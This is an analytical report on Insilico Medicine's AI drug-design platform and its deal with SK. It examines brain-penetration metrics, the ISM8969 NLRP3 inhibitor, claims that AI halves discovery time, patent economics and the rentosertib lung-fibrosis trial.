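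Finding a reasonably strong compound from 13 molecules is a good result, particularly with a predicted structure. But the experiment measured only how the compounds bound to CDK20. A compound that binds well can still dissolve poorly, break down within minutes or never reach the brain.

Ivanenkov and colleagues estimate that a first run gives an average user one to five molecules worth making and an expert 10 to 20. If so, the results depend considerably on who sets up the software.

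Novelty is also partly a matter of judgement. In 2019 Insilico published molecules that GENTRL had designed against DDR1, another protein. Scientists at Relay Therapeutics, an American drug company, objected that the molecule tested in mice resembled ponatinib, an existing cancer drug. Insilico replied that it was still new enough to patent, and that a small budget favours molecules that are cheap to make. SK will own the compounds from its agreement, so it needs them to differ enough from existing drugs to get strong patents.

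#### Later additions

Insilico has since added several tools, listed in its *Design and optimize small molecules with Generative AI and Physics-based methods*. One uses the physics of atoms to calculate how similar molecules differ in binding strength. Others suggest how to synthesise a molecule, or predict which other kinases (a large family of enzymes that includes TNIK and BTK) it might affect. The additions also include a broader set of predictions for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity.

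The 2023 paper describes no scoring module specifically for brain entry. Users could still set narrower ranges for properties such as size and oiliness, or add their own predictor. They can now also train a model on their own measurements, such as how much of each compound entered the brain in animal tests.

### How the brain keeps drugs out

In most of the body, small molecules can leak out of the blood through gaps between the cells that line the smallest vessels. In the brain, bands of protein called **tight junctions** close these gaps. A drug therefore has to pass through the cells themselves, crossing their fatty outer membranes. Small, moderately oily molecules do this best. Molecules that carry a strong charge, or that form many hydrogen bonds with water, mostly stay in the blood.

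The cells also have **efflux pumps**, proteins that push drugs back into the blood. The best known is **P-glycoprotein**, which can move drugs with very different structures. The diarrhoea medicine loperamide is an opioid, but at normal doses P-glycoprotein keeps nearly all of it out of the brain, so it doesn't affect people the way morphine does.

Chemists can test for this early by growing a layer of cells that contain the pump and measuring how fast a compound crosses in each direction. If the compound moves much faster in the direction the pump pushes, they usually change the molecule or drop it.

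### Total and unbound drug

A drug that enters the brain may still have little effect there, because much of it can bind to fats and proteins in the tissue. Only the unbound drug can act on the target.

Researchers used to rely mainly on *K*p, the total concentration of drug in the brain divided by the total concentration in plasma, the liquid part of blood. They now prefer *K*p,uu, which compares only the unbound drug. Loryan, Reichel and colleagues (2022), in *Unbound Brain-to-Plasma Partition Coefficient, Kp,uu,brain*, give both the definition and the usual way of estimating it:

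*K*p,uu = unbound concentration in brain ÷ unbound concentration in plasma

*K*p,uu ≈ *K*p × (unbound fraction in brain ÷ unbound fraction in plasma)

The two measures can rank compounds in opposite orders, as with these invented compounds:

| | Compound A | Compound B |
|---|---|---|
| Total in plasma | 1,000 nM | 1,000 nM |
| Unbound in plasma | 100 nM (10%) | 100 nM (10%) |
| Total in brain | 3,000 nM | 500 nM |
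| Unbound in brain | 30 nM (1%) | 100 nM (20%) |
| *K*p | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| *K*p,uu | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The brain contains six times as much of compound A as of compound B, but less than a third as much of A as of B can act on the target. A chemist who looked only at *K*p would therefore choose the wrong compound.

The difference is also large for some real drugs. *Susceptibility of juvenile and adult blood–brain barrier to endothelin-1* reports that 20.4% of the blood-pressure drug prazosin was unbound in plasma, compared with 7.1% in brain tissue. If the total concentrations were equal, the unbound concentration in the brain would be about 35% of that in plasma.

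A *K*p,uu near 1 usually means the drug crosses the blood-brain barrier passively, or that pumps move it in and out at similar rates, according to *Pharmacokinetics of Novel Dopamine Transporter Inhibitor CE-123 and Modafinil*. A value well below 1 suggests efflux pumps are removing the drug, and a value above 1 suggests something may be carrying it in.

Loryan and colleagues surveyed 14 drug companies, and 79% called the unbound ratio "game-changing" for their research. The respondents were chosen because they had published on the subject, and they also co-wrote the paper, so their enthusiasm is not surprising. But the argument for the ratio is strong, and *Modeling Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability to Solutes and Drugs In Vivo* also says it has largely replaced older measures.

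The most direct way to measure *K*p,uu is to put a fine probe into a living animal's brain and collect the unbound drug. This is slow and expensive, so companies more often measure the total amount in the brain and use ground-up brain tissue to estimate how much of it is unbound. In people, researchers usually have to rely on spinal fluid, where the drug level doesn't always match the level in the fluid around brain cells. Inflammation can loosen the barrier or change the activity of its pumps, so a result from healthy rats may not apply to a patient with a neuroimmune disorder.

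### A quick score for brain drugs

Nobody can measure *K*p,uu for thousands of molecules that exist only in a computer. In 2010 Travis Wager and colleagues at Pfizer published a quick alternative, the **CNS multiparameter optimisation (MPO) score**. It gives a molecule up to 1 point for each of six properties, with fractions of a point for intermediate values, and adds them up.

Compound 45, an experimental epilepsy compound from *New Phenylglycinamide Derivatives with Hybrid Structure as Candidates for New Broad-Spectrum Anticonvulsants*, makes a convenient example:

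| Property | Full point | No points | Compound 45 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oiliness (log P) | 3 or less | Above 5 | 2.04 | 1.00 |
| Oiliness at the blood's acidity (log D) | 2 or less | Above 4 | About 2.04 | 0.98 |
| Molecular weight | 360 or less | Above 500 | 337.4 | 1.00 |
| Polar surface area | 40 to 90 Å² | 20 or less, or above 120 | 52.65 | 1.00 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | None | 4 or more | 1 | 0.83 |
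| Strength of the most basic group (pKa) | 8 or less | Above 10 | Below 8 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.8** |

Log P compares a compound's concentration in an oily liquid with its concentration in water, and each extra point means the ratio is ten times higher. Polar surface area measures the part of a molecule's surface that attracts water, mostly around oxygen and nitrogen atoms. Hydrogen-bond donors are hydrogen atoms attached to oxygen or nitrogen, and they also bind to water.

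The calculation assumes that compound 45 has almost no charge in the blood, so its log D is about the same as its log P and it gets the maximum score for pKa. The result matches the published score of 5.8.

A score of 4 or more is generally good. Wager's team found that 74% of 119 marketed CNS drugs scored at least 4, compared with 60% of 108 Pfizer CNS candidates. About a quarter of the marketed drugs scored below 4, so a company that rejected every compound under 4 would lose some good ones.

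*Experimental and Computational Methods to Assess Central Nervous System Penetration* points out that the score can also change considerably depending on the software used to calculate the properties, and that it relies too much on oiliness, which it counts twice.

Another test suggests that polar surface area alone, a much simpler measure, may predict brain entry better than the MPO score. *Quantitative Structural Thresholds for Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability Derived from Experimental logBB Measurements* compared surface area with an approximate MPO score. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, surface area got 0.731 and the MPO score got 0.625. Only about a third of the compounds that enter the brain met the MPO threshold.

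This comparison is a little unfair to Wager's method, because the researchers had to approximate log D and gave every compound half a point for pKa. The data were also for total drug in the brain, so a compound could count as a success just because it stuck to fat there. Still, the MPO score is better for sorting a long list of designs than for deciding whether a particular compound will work.

### How a more potent drug can work less well

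Chemists often make a molecule more potent by adding atoms that fill a gap in the target's pocket or form another bond with the target. Many of these changes make it harder for the drug to enter the brain or stay unbound there.

A chlorine atom, for example, can fit well into an oily part of a pocket. Adding one to compound 45 raises its weight to 371.9 and its log P to about 2.6, and lowers its MPO score to 5.5. A version with two chlorines scores about 5.0 by the same calculation. The extra oiliness may help the molecule cross membranes, but it also makes more of the drug stick to proteins and brain fat.

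Polar groups can lower the score more. Adding an amide group (CONH₂) to compound 45 to form hydrogen bonds with the target would increase its molecular weight by about 43, its polar surface area by 43 Å² and its hydrogen-bond donors by two. Its score would fall by a full point, to about 4.8. Extra hydrogen bonds also make P-glycoprotein more likely to remove a drug.

Suppose a compound blocks half its target's activity at 10 nM and has a *K*p,uu of 0.8. Chemists modify it so that 2 nM is enough, but its *K*p,uu falls to 0.1. If the unbound concentration in plasma is 20 nM in both cases, the unbound concentration in the brain is 16 nM for the original compound and 2 nM for the modified one. The original is then at 1.6 times the concentration that blocks half the target's activity, while the modified compound only just reaches that concentration. The modified compound is therefore less effective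 in the brain, even though it is five times as potent in a test tube.

A larger dose might make up for a low *K*p,uu, but it would also expose the liver and the rest of the body to more of the drug. Still, a drug that is potent and safe enough does not need a perfect *K*p,uu. Loryan and colleagues likewise say that a compound with a poor ratio can go forward if a safe dose would put enough unbound drug in the brain.

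Software that evaluates many properties at once could be useful here. Chemists who spend a year working on potency and then discover that their molecule doesn't enter the brain well may have to start again with a different structure. Chemistry42 can penalise such molecules from the first run, but only if it predicts brain entry reasonably accurately.

### ISM8969

ISM8969, the NLRP3 inhibitor Insilico shares with Hygtia, is the best evidence of what Insilico can do in this area. It has to cross the blood-brain barrier in sufficient amounts, as would any drug SK might want for inflammation inside the brain. Insilico designed it with Chemistry42 and chose it as a preclinical candidate in December 2024.

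The main published results come from mice with a version of Parkinson's disease. Researchers tested how the animals moved around an open space, how well they stayed on a rotating rod and how strongly they gripped (Insilico Medicine, 2025). Mice on higher doses did better, and at 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight their performance approached that of healthy mice.

These results are encouraging but hard to assess because the company's announcement omits how many mice the researchers used, how they caused the disease, and whether they began treatment before or after the damage. A benefit from early treatment might not carry over to patients, who have usually lost many dopamine-producing cells by the time of diagnosis.

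Better movement also doesn't prove that the drug worked inside the brain, since calming immune cells elsewhere in the body could help the animals indirectly. Insilico could check this using ISM5059, another NLRP3 inhibitor, which it chose as a preclinical candidate in February 2026. BioWorld describes ISM5059 as "peripherally restricted", meaning it stays mostly outside the brain. If ISM8969 helped the same kind of mice much more than ISM5059 did, at doses that blocked NLRP3 equally well in the blood, the difference would probably be due to ISM8969's action in the brain.

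Insilico calls ISM8969's entry into the brain "desirable" and "robust", but its announcements give no *K*p,uu or unbound brain concentration. They also don't explain how the company used Chemistry42 to design a molecule that enters the brain. The software may have scored designs for brain entry from the start, or chemists may have tested many compounds and picked the few that got in. SK presumably had the chance to ask for these details before signing, but outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed.

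#### The Hygtia agreement

Insilico announced the agreement with Hygtia on 20 January 2026. Each company holds half of the worldwide rights. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), Insilico can receive up to $66 million, including $10 million upfront. Insilico will run the Phase 1 trial, and Hygtia will then handle later trials, regulatory applications and sales.

The $10 million bought half the rights to one drug, ISM8969, and is more than twice what SK paid upfront for work on three targets. The difference fits the pattern in Insilico's other agreements, because ISM8969 already existed and had finished the safety studies that regulators require. Insilico kept the other half of the rights, so it has more at stake in ISM8969 than it will have in SK's compounds.

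Hygtia is a very young company to lead the later trials. It was about five months old when it signed, though Fosun Pharma and a related investment fund back it.

#### The first human trial

Three days after the agreement, Insilico announced that the FDA had cleared ISM8969 for human testing. Insilico Medicine (2026) described a Phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers and said the clearance made a US study possible.

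The first trial is in Australia, where companies often run early studies because approval is quick and the government refunds part of the cost. Insilico announced on 17 June, five days before the SK agreement, that the first volunteer had taken the drug. Its notice to the Hong Kong exchange, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的NLRP3抑制剂ISM8969 I期临床试验首例人体给药* (2026), gives the design:

| Feature | Design |
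|---|---|
| Participants | About 80 healthy people and 20 obese adults at risk of cardiovascular disease |
| Location | One centre in Australia |
| Comparison | Placebo, assigned at random; neither staff nor volunteers know who gets which |
| Doses | Single doses that increase from group to group, then repeated doses that do the same |
| Measurements | Safety, tolerability, how the body handles the drug and how the drug affects the body |

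Insilico still names Parkinson's as a disease it hopes to treat, but the trial includes no Parkinson's patients. It may include obese volunteers because obesity often causes mild, long-lasting inflammation. If the drug works, inflammation markers in their blood could fall, whereas healthy people may not have much inflammation to reduce. Insilico and Hygtia may also be considering the drug for heart or metabolic disease, which would be a larger market and might be easier to study than Parkinson's.

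The trial could show that ISM8969 is safe at a dose that blocks NLRP3 in the blood. To show that the drug enters the human brain, the researchers would also need spinal fluid from some volunteers, or a suitable brain scan. Neither is in Insilico's outline of the trial, and the company does not appear to have released any results yet.

The Swiss company AC Immune, a competitor, has already reported this kind of evidence for its own NLRP3 inhibitor, ACI-19764. In August, Pinching (2026) reported in *AC Immune reports positive phase 1 data for ACI‑19764* that the drug was found in the spinal fluid of healthy volunteers in Europe. Daily doses of 10 milligrams or less produced concentrations above the level needed to block 90% of the target's activity. The drug's concentration in the blood took more than 30 hours to fall by half, so one pill a day should be enough. Higher doses reduced the release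 of IL-1β in blood samples more than lower doses did.

AC Immune's preliminary results show that a pill can block NLRP3 and enter the human CNS, but not that blocking NLRP3 helps people with Parkinson's. Insilico calls ISM8969 "potential best-in-class", but the company would need human data at least as good as AC Immune's to support that.

### Tenacia and CMS

Insilico's agreement with Tenacia gives less information about its brain research. The two companies first signed in 2025 and added a compound in March 2026. Fierce Biotech quotes a description of the compound as one "with defined properties for challenging neurological diseases", which could apply to almost any brain drug.

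In July, three weeks after the SK announcement, Insilico also expanded its work on CNS diseases with the Chinese company China Medical System (CMS) (Insilico Medicine, *Deepening Collaboration in AI-Powered R&D Acceleration*, 2026).

### Antibodies and other large molecules

Most of the "advanced new modalities" that Zhavoronkov mentioned would have an even harder time entering the brain than small molecules do.

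An antibody weighs about 150,000 daltons, compared with 337 for compound 45. It is far too large and too strongly attracted to water to pass through a cell membrane, and tight junctions stop it from passing between the cells. Its concentration in the brain is typically only about a thousandth of that in the blood. Large doses can sometimes make up for this, as the effect of Alector's AL002 on microglia suggests.

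Companies including Roche and Denali have tried to get antibodies across the barrier by attaching them to something the brain already takes in. Barrier cells have receptors that collect iron from the blood by binding its carrier protein, transferrin. An antibody with an extra part that binds the same receptor can travel across with it. The extra part must not bind too tightly, or the antibody may stay attached to the barrier instead of entering the brain. The extra part can also affect young red blood cells, which need iron and have many of the same receptors.

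Doctors can instead inject a drug into the spinal fluid, as they do with tofersen for ALS. This avoids the barrier, but patients need repeated injections into the lower back, and the drug may spread unevenly through the brain.

Even an antibody that enters the brain normally stays outside the cells. It could act on a receptor such as TREM2 or on a cytokine, but not easily on NLRP3 or BTK, which are inside cells. To target those proteins, a company might try a degrader, a molecule that attaches a protein to the cell's disposal system. Degraders usually consist of two joined drug-like parts and often weigh 700 to 1,000 daltons. They are much smaller than antibodies but would still score zero for molecular weight on Wager's scale.

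Large molecules make more sense if one of SK's targets is mostly in the blood, as ocrelizumab's target is. Chemistry42 designs only small molecules, so Insilico would need other software to design an antibody.

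## Laboratory testing and the claim that AI halves the time

After Chemistry42 produces designs, chemists have to make the best ones and biologists test them. This laboratory work takes up most of the time between choosing a target and naming a preclinical candidate, so the claim that AI halves that time depends largely on how much of this work the software can remove.

### From a design to a preclinical candidate

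Researchers usually start with quick, cheap tests, and only the compounds that pass go on to animals:

1. Chemists make a few milligrams of each compound and check its purity. A simple molecule may take days, but one that needs ten reactions in a row can take more than a month.
2. Biologists measure how tightly the compound binds to the target and whether it changes what cells do. To test an NLRP3 inhibitor, for example, they can provoke human immune cells and measure how much IL-1β comes out. They also check related proteins for unwanted effects.
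3. They mix the compound with liver cells to see how quickly enzymes break it down.
4. They give it to rats or mice and measure how much unbound drug reaches the brain.
5. They treat animals that have a version of the disease.
6. They give healthy animals increasing doses and look for damage to the blood and organs.

A compound can fail at any step, and chemists use the result to redesign it. For example, if liver enzymes destroy it within minutes, chemists can change the part of the molecule that the enzymes attack. They then have to repeat the earlier tests on the new version.

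Insilico's work on a new kind of painkiller gives some idea of the time involved. On an earnings call in August, Insilico Medicine (2026) said it had spent eight months validating the target, called Target Z. Its scientists bred mice without the target and found them less sensitive to pain. In June 2025, Zhavoronkov told the investment bank TD Cowen (2025) about a compound that worked better than morphine in some animal experiments but did not enter the brain. This was probably an early Target Z compound. In July 2026, 13 months later, Insilico nominated a Target Z compound that does enter the brain, ISM9528.

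### Which steps software can shorten

Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that computing takes up about three weeks, or less, of an 18-month programme. Even instant computing would therefore shorten the programme by less than 4%. Software can save much more time if its designs are good enough that chemists need fewer rounds of synthesis and testing.

Suppose chemists make 12 compounds per round and each round takes six weeks. A programme that needs 240 compounds would take 120 weeks. If better designs reduced that number to 72, it would take 36 weeks, saving more than a year and a half. A company could also save time by hiring more chemists and making more compounds at once.

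Insilico's 2019 experiment with GENTRL shows how fast a single round can be. The company designed, made and tested six molecules in 46 days, including 21 days of computing. Four of the six worked, and one was tested in mice. But a molecule that works in an early test is still far from being a preclinical candidate.

Some steps take a fixed amount of time. A 28-day toxicity study needs 28 days of dosing, and Insilico usually completes one in at least two species before it nominates a candidate. Animals also need time to develop a disease and respond to treatment.

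The formal safety studies after nomination usually take another 9 to 12 months. Zhavoronkov said AI saves little time at this stage, and that the company can no longer change the molecule once the studies begin. Insilico hopes to file an IND for ISM9528 in the second quarter of 2027, 9 to 11 months after nomination, which fits the usual timeline.

### Comparing the companies' claims

Insilico consistently gives its own time as 12 to 18 months, but it has compared this with different figures for the conventional time. In June, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the conventional time as "up to 4 years". When it launched a set of tests for AI in drug discovery, Insilico Medicine gave 2.5 to more than 4 years, and The Korea Herald gave a similar range in its report on the SK agreement. In August, Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gave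 4.5 years.

SK's Hwang told Herald Business and other outlets that Pharma.AI could cut the time from 4.5 years to two. Herald Business also reported that SK expected a reduction of nearly 50%.

| Claim | Time with AI | Conventional time | Reduction | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico Medicine, August | 12–18 months | 4.5 years | 67–78% | Target discovery to preclinical candidate |
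| Insilico Medicine, June | 12–18 months | Up to 4 years | Up to 63–75% | Target to preclinical candidate |
| Insilico Medicine, benchmark launch | 12–18 months | 2.5 to 4 years or more | 40–75% or more | Up to preclinical candidate |
| Hwang, June | 2 years | 4.5 years | 56% | Finding a compound and taking it to "the preclinical stage" |
| SK's announcement, June | Not given | Not given | Nearly 50% | Identifying candidates |

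Hwang's 56% is close to SK's "nearly 50%". Hwang's two-year estimate is more surprising, since Insilico averages 12 to 18 months, and especially since the partners had apparently chosen their targets before they signed. SK may be allowing extra time because brain drugs are difficult to develop. Hwang may also have included the formal safety studies, which would bring Insilico's usual time to 21 to 30 months. In that case, 4.5 years is the wrong comparison, because Insilico uses that figure for work that ends before those studies.

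The reported time also depends on the starting point. Insilico gives its average from target discovery, but for ISM0676, an obesity drug, it counted 14 months from "project initiation". The two dates may be close for a well-known target but far apart for a new one. Zhavoronkov said in August that the striking results in mice without Target Z had come almost two years earlier. The programme therefore probably took around two years or more from target discovery to nomination, longer than Insilico's average. It could still have taken under 18 months if counted from when chemists began designing the final series of molecules.

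#### Where the 4.5 years comes from

Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, cites the consultancy Frost & Sullivan as the source of the 4.5-year figure. Companies listing in Hong Kong normally pay for this kind of market research.

The number is much older than the prospectus. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published a model of drug development that allowed one year to find hits, 18 months to turn them into leads and two years to optimise the leads, a total of 4.5 years. If Frost & Sullivan's figure comes from the same source, it describes the industry as it was more than 15 years ago. The figure also leaves out target discovery, which Insilico includes in its own timeline, so this part of the comparison is unfair to Insilico.

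A larger problem with the comparison works in Insilico's favour. Zhavoronkov told TD Cowen that 4.5 years was the usual time "if the target is novel", but by the company's August count only 6 of its 33 candidates are first-in-class, meaning nobody else is working on the target in the same disease. Most of the others are meant to improve on drugs for targets that other companies are already pursuing. The 12-to-18-month average therefore comes mainly from easier programmes than those the 4.5-year figure describes. For many of them, the 2.5 years at the low end of the usual range is probably a fairer comparison, and it implies a saving of 40% to 60%.

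The draft prospectus also makes a simpler error, giving 18 months as the time from the discovery of TNIK, rentosertib's target, to the first human trial. Zhavoronkov has said that the 18 months ended at the preclinical candidate. Insilico announced that progress in February 2021, and the prospectus dates the drug's move into clinical testing to December of that year. The first trial therefore probably began about 28 months after the target's discovery.

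### Insilico's record since 2021

Insilico published data in 2025 on the 22 candidates it had nominated between 2021 and 2024. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* (2025) reports an average of about 13 months and about 70 synthesised molecules per programme. The fastest programme, on a cancer target called QPCTL, took nine months, and the slowest took 18.

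Rentosertib's programme cost about $2 million over 18 months. SK's upfront $1.5 million per target would cover about three-quarters of that, not counting any rise in costs since 2021.

Insilico counted 31 candidates by June 2026 and 33 by August. It has since announced at least two more, in *Breaking the Safety Barrier* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) in September and *AI Against Aging Target* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) on 4 December, which would bring the total to at least 35. It had 13 IND clearances in both June and August. These cover at most 12 different compounds, because the thirteenth was for an inhaled form of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in April.

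The number of candidates per year is a poor measure of speed. Insilico nominated nine in 2022, about two in 2025 and another nine in the first eight months of 2026. Zhavoronkov said the company slowed down after 2022 for financial reasons, not for lack of capacity. Its stock market listing at the end of 2025 may explain much of the increase in 2026.

The published averages also leave out programmes that never produced a candidate. If Insilico had also abandoned eight programmes after 18 months each, it would still report an average of 13 months for the 22 that succeeded, but it would have done 19.5 months of work for every candidate. SK has three targets and no guarantee that any of them will yield a drug, so it would benefit from knowing how many programmes Insilico abandoned.

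Insilico's record after nomination is better evidence of quality. Zhavoronkov said that none of its candidates had failed in the formal safety studies. The industry failure rate is about 30%, according to Paul's paper, and at that rate the chance of all 12 compounds passing would be about 1.4%. However, Insilico's count excludes candidates it stopped for "strategic" reasons, and a company may be more likely to cite such reasons when a compound looks weak.

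### How much of the saving comes from AI

Insilico has compared its own programmes with an industry average, but many things other than software can make a programme faster than average. In a fair test, two teams with the same budget and laboratories would work on the same targets, and only one would use Pharma.AI.

A good starting point can shorten a drug project. Pfizer's COVID-19 drug nirmatrelvir reached its first volunteers about a year after the project began, because the company's chemists already had a compound against an earlier coronavirus and Pfizer gave the work exceptional priority.

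Another is location, because contract laboratories in China can make and test compounds quickly, often with several teams working at once. If working there saves the two years that Zhavoronkov mentioned to Gordon, a conventional programme of 4.5 years would take 2.5 years in China, and Insilico's 12 to 18 months would still be a considerable improvement. But a conventional programme of 2.5 to 4 years would take six months to two years there. Insilico's times fall within that range, so working in China could by itself account for the entire saving.

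This calculation takes a rough remark literally, but Zhavoronkov made a similar point in August, when he said that leading AI companies without people and laboratories in China would not catch up with Insilico soon. Outside contractors also do much of Insilico's work. They received $24.4 million of the $49.3 million it spent on research in the first half of 2026, although that includes the cost of human trials.

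Insilico is running its own partial test in Abu Dhabi. In April it nominated ISM0387, a cancer drug and the first candidate it has discovered in the United Arab Emirates. Zhavoronkov had earlier described a plan to discover a drug with only four people there. But under that plan they could send much of the laboratory work elsewhere, so even a fast result would not show how much of the speed came from the software and how much from the contractors.

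Companies also nominate candidates by different standards, which could distort the comparison, but probably not in Insilico's favour. Some nominate a candidate after toxicity studies of only a week or two, whereas Insilico's 28-day studies in two species are fairly demanding.

#### Evidence from other companies

Other companies that use AI have reported similar times. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon said they had found DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in under 12 months. They also compared their time with a conventional 4.5 years. In 2024 the American company Recursion said it had taken a cancer drug, REC-1245, from target identification to the start of formal safety studies in under 18 months.

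These examples make it less likely that Insilico's results depend entirely on Chinese laboratories. However, companies choose which programmes to publicise, and DSP-1181 did not get beyond Phase 1.

Boston Consulting Group found a smaller effect when it looked at many companies' programmes in 2022. Several AI programmes had completed all their discovery and preclinical work in under four years, compared with a historical five to six. That is a saving of at least 20% to 33% over a period that includes safety studies, which AI does little to shorten.

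This evidence suggests that AI saves some time, mostly by reducing the number of compounds chemists have to make. Halving the time compared with SK's past methods is plausible, but software may account for less than half of the saving. SK would get its compounds sooner whatever the cause. The cause matters more for SK's plan to build its own AI capability from the project's data, because those data will not give it access to faster laboratories.

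### Why results in animals often don't carry over

A faster programme reaches human trials sooner, but it still relies on animal tests to predict whether the drug will work, and for neuroimmune diseases those predictions are often wrong.

The standard animal model of multiple sclerosis is experimental autoimmune encephalomyelitis (EAE). Researchers inject mice with a piece of a myelin protein and a substance that provokes a strong immune response. Within about two weeks, T cells attack the animals' myelin and many of the mice become partly paralysed.

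EAE is useful for studying how immune cells get into the nervous system, but it differs from MS. Researchers know what triggered the attack and when, whereas MS has no known single trigger and may begin years before anyone notices it. T cells do most of the damage in the usual forms of EAE, while B cells are also important in MS. Laboratory mice are usually young and genetically almost identical, and researchers often start treatment before the animals have symptoms.

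Ustekinumab, an antibody that blocks interleukin-12 and interleukin-23, is a well-documented example. These two cytokines help activate T cells. Mice that cannot make interleukin-23 are resistant to EAE, and blocking both cytokines also protected marmosets, which are much more closely related to humans. But in a 2008 trial of 249 people with relapsing MS, none of four dosing schedules reduced new areas of inflammation on brain scans. One likely reason is that these cytokines matter most when the immune attack is starting, and the patients' disease was already well established. The drug works for psoriasis and Crohn's disease, so a weak antibody alone doesn't explain its failure in MS.

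Lenercept, the TNF blocker that increased relapses in people with MS, is an even worse case, because blocking TNF had protected animals from EAE.

Research with EAE has also produced successes, including natalizumab, an effective MS drug that keeps immune cells from entering the brain. Animal tests are much more reliable for measuring whether a compound reaches the brain or finding a toxic dose than for predicting whether patients will improve. SK and Insilico could reduce the risk by testing their compounds in more than one disease model and in human cells, and by starting treatment after the animals fall ill. This would take longer, so a team under pressure to nominate a candidate in 12 months may be tempted to skip some of it.

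### What two saved years are worth

Hwang said that shorter development would give SK two more years of exclusive sales, but that depends on when the partners file their patents.

A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing. Companies usually apply for a patent on a new drug after they have made and tested a group of related compounds, which may be well into the discovery programme. Time saved before filing brings the drug to market earlier, but the patent also expires earlier, so SK gains extra years of protected sales only from time saved after filing.

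The following example assumes that a successful drug matches cenobamate's current US sales, about $565 million a year, from launch until its patent expires. It discounts sales at 10% a year and counts years from the start of the project.

| | Patent filed | Launch | Patent expires | Protected sales | Value at project start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time saved | Year 3 | Year 15 | Year 23 | 8 years | $720 million |
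| Two years saved before filing | Year 1 | Year 13 | Year 21 | 8 years | $870 million |
| Two years saved after filing | Year 3 | Year 13 | Year 23 | 10 years | $1,010 million |

Saving two years is worth about $150 million if the time is saved before filing and $280 million if it is saved after. Most of the time Insilico claims to save comes before the preclinical candidate is chosen, so some of the saving would probably come before filing and some after.

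American law could reduce the benefit further. Drug companies can apply to extend a patent by up to five years to make up for time spent on trials and regulatory review, but the extended patent cannot run for more than 14 years after approval. A drug with eight years left at approval could get five more, for a total of 13, while a drug with ten years left could get only four more, for a total of 14. Saving two years after filing would then add only one year of protected sales.

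These amounts are also sales, not profit, and they assume that the drug succeeds. With a 5% chance of approval, the expected gain in sales falls to between $8 million and $14 million per drug. That is still more than SK's entire upfront payment, but only a small fraction of the agreement's headline value. A modest improvement in the chance of success would be worth more to SK than saving two years. In this example, raising the chance from 5% to 7% would add about as much as the larger gain, even if development were no faster.

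## What human trials show, and the odds for a neurological drug

SK's president, Lee Dong-hoon, chose Insilico partly for its results in people. 헤럴드경제 quoted him calling Insilico the first "AI-native" company (one founded around AI) to achieve proof of concept in humans. He was presumably referring to rentosertib, the Insilico compound with the strongest published results.

### The rentosertib trial

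Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

Rentosertib blocks TNIK, an enzyme that relays several of the signals behind scarring and inflammation. PandaOmics ranked TNIK first among the kinases it considered for IPF, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Cancer researchers had already studied the enzyme for years, though it was new as a target for lung scarring. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls it a well-characterised target, which SK's targets may not be.

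The first trials were in healthy people, including 78 volunteers in one Phase 1 study (*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). Insilico then ran GENESIS-IPF, a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Eighteen patients took 30 milligrams once a day, 18 took 30 milligrams twice a day, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day and 17 took a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking.

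The main aim was to test safety. Twelve of the 17 people on placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 13 of 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of 18 in each of the other two groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists low potassium among the rarer side effects.

The result that attracted attention was a change in forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by members of the trial team, reports that FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval, 10.9 to 185.9 mL). On placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval, a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL).

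The two intervals overlap, but the difference between the groups, about 119 mL, is more useful. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range for that difference of about 10 mL worse than placebo to 245 mL better. The drug probably helped, but chance could still explain the result. Insilico also highlighted the best of three doses, which makes a lucky result more likely.

With groups this small, one patient can change the average a lot. In one patient on placebo and one on the lowest dose, FVC readings at screening and at the start of treatment differed by more than 600 mL. An error of that size in one of 17 patients would move the group's average by about 35 mL, more than the decline reported for placebo. In its first announcement, in November 2024, Insilico reported a placebo decline of 62.3 mL, three times the published figure.

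Blood tests gave some evidence that the drug was acting on scar tissue. Levels of COL1A1, a protein used to make collagen, fell most in patients on the highest dose, and patients whose levels fell more tended to gain more lung function. But the researchers measured many proteins and planned this part of the trial as exploratory.

### What 12 weeks can and cannot show

A trial like this can show how the body handles the drug in patients, whether common side effects are tolerable, and whether it is promising enough to justify a larger trial. It cannot show whether the benefit lasts or patients live longer. It could also miss a serious side effect. If the drug badly harmed one patient in 50, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 54 people who took it would be harmed in that way.

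Two earlier IPF drugs had very different results in the next stage of testing. Ziritaxestat, from the Belgian company Galapagos, was tested for 12 weeks in only 23 people. FVC rose by 8 mL on the drug and fell by 87 mL on placebo, a difference not much smaller than rentosertib's. Galapagos then tested it in about 1,300 people and stopped in 2021, because the drug did not help and more patients were dying on it than on placebo.

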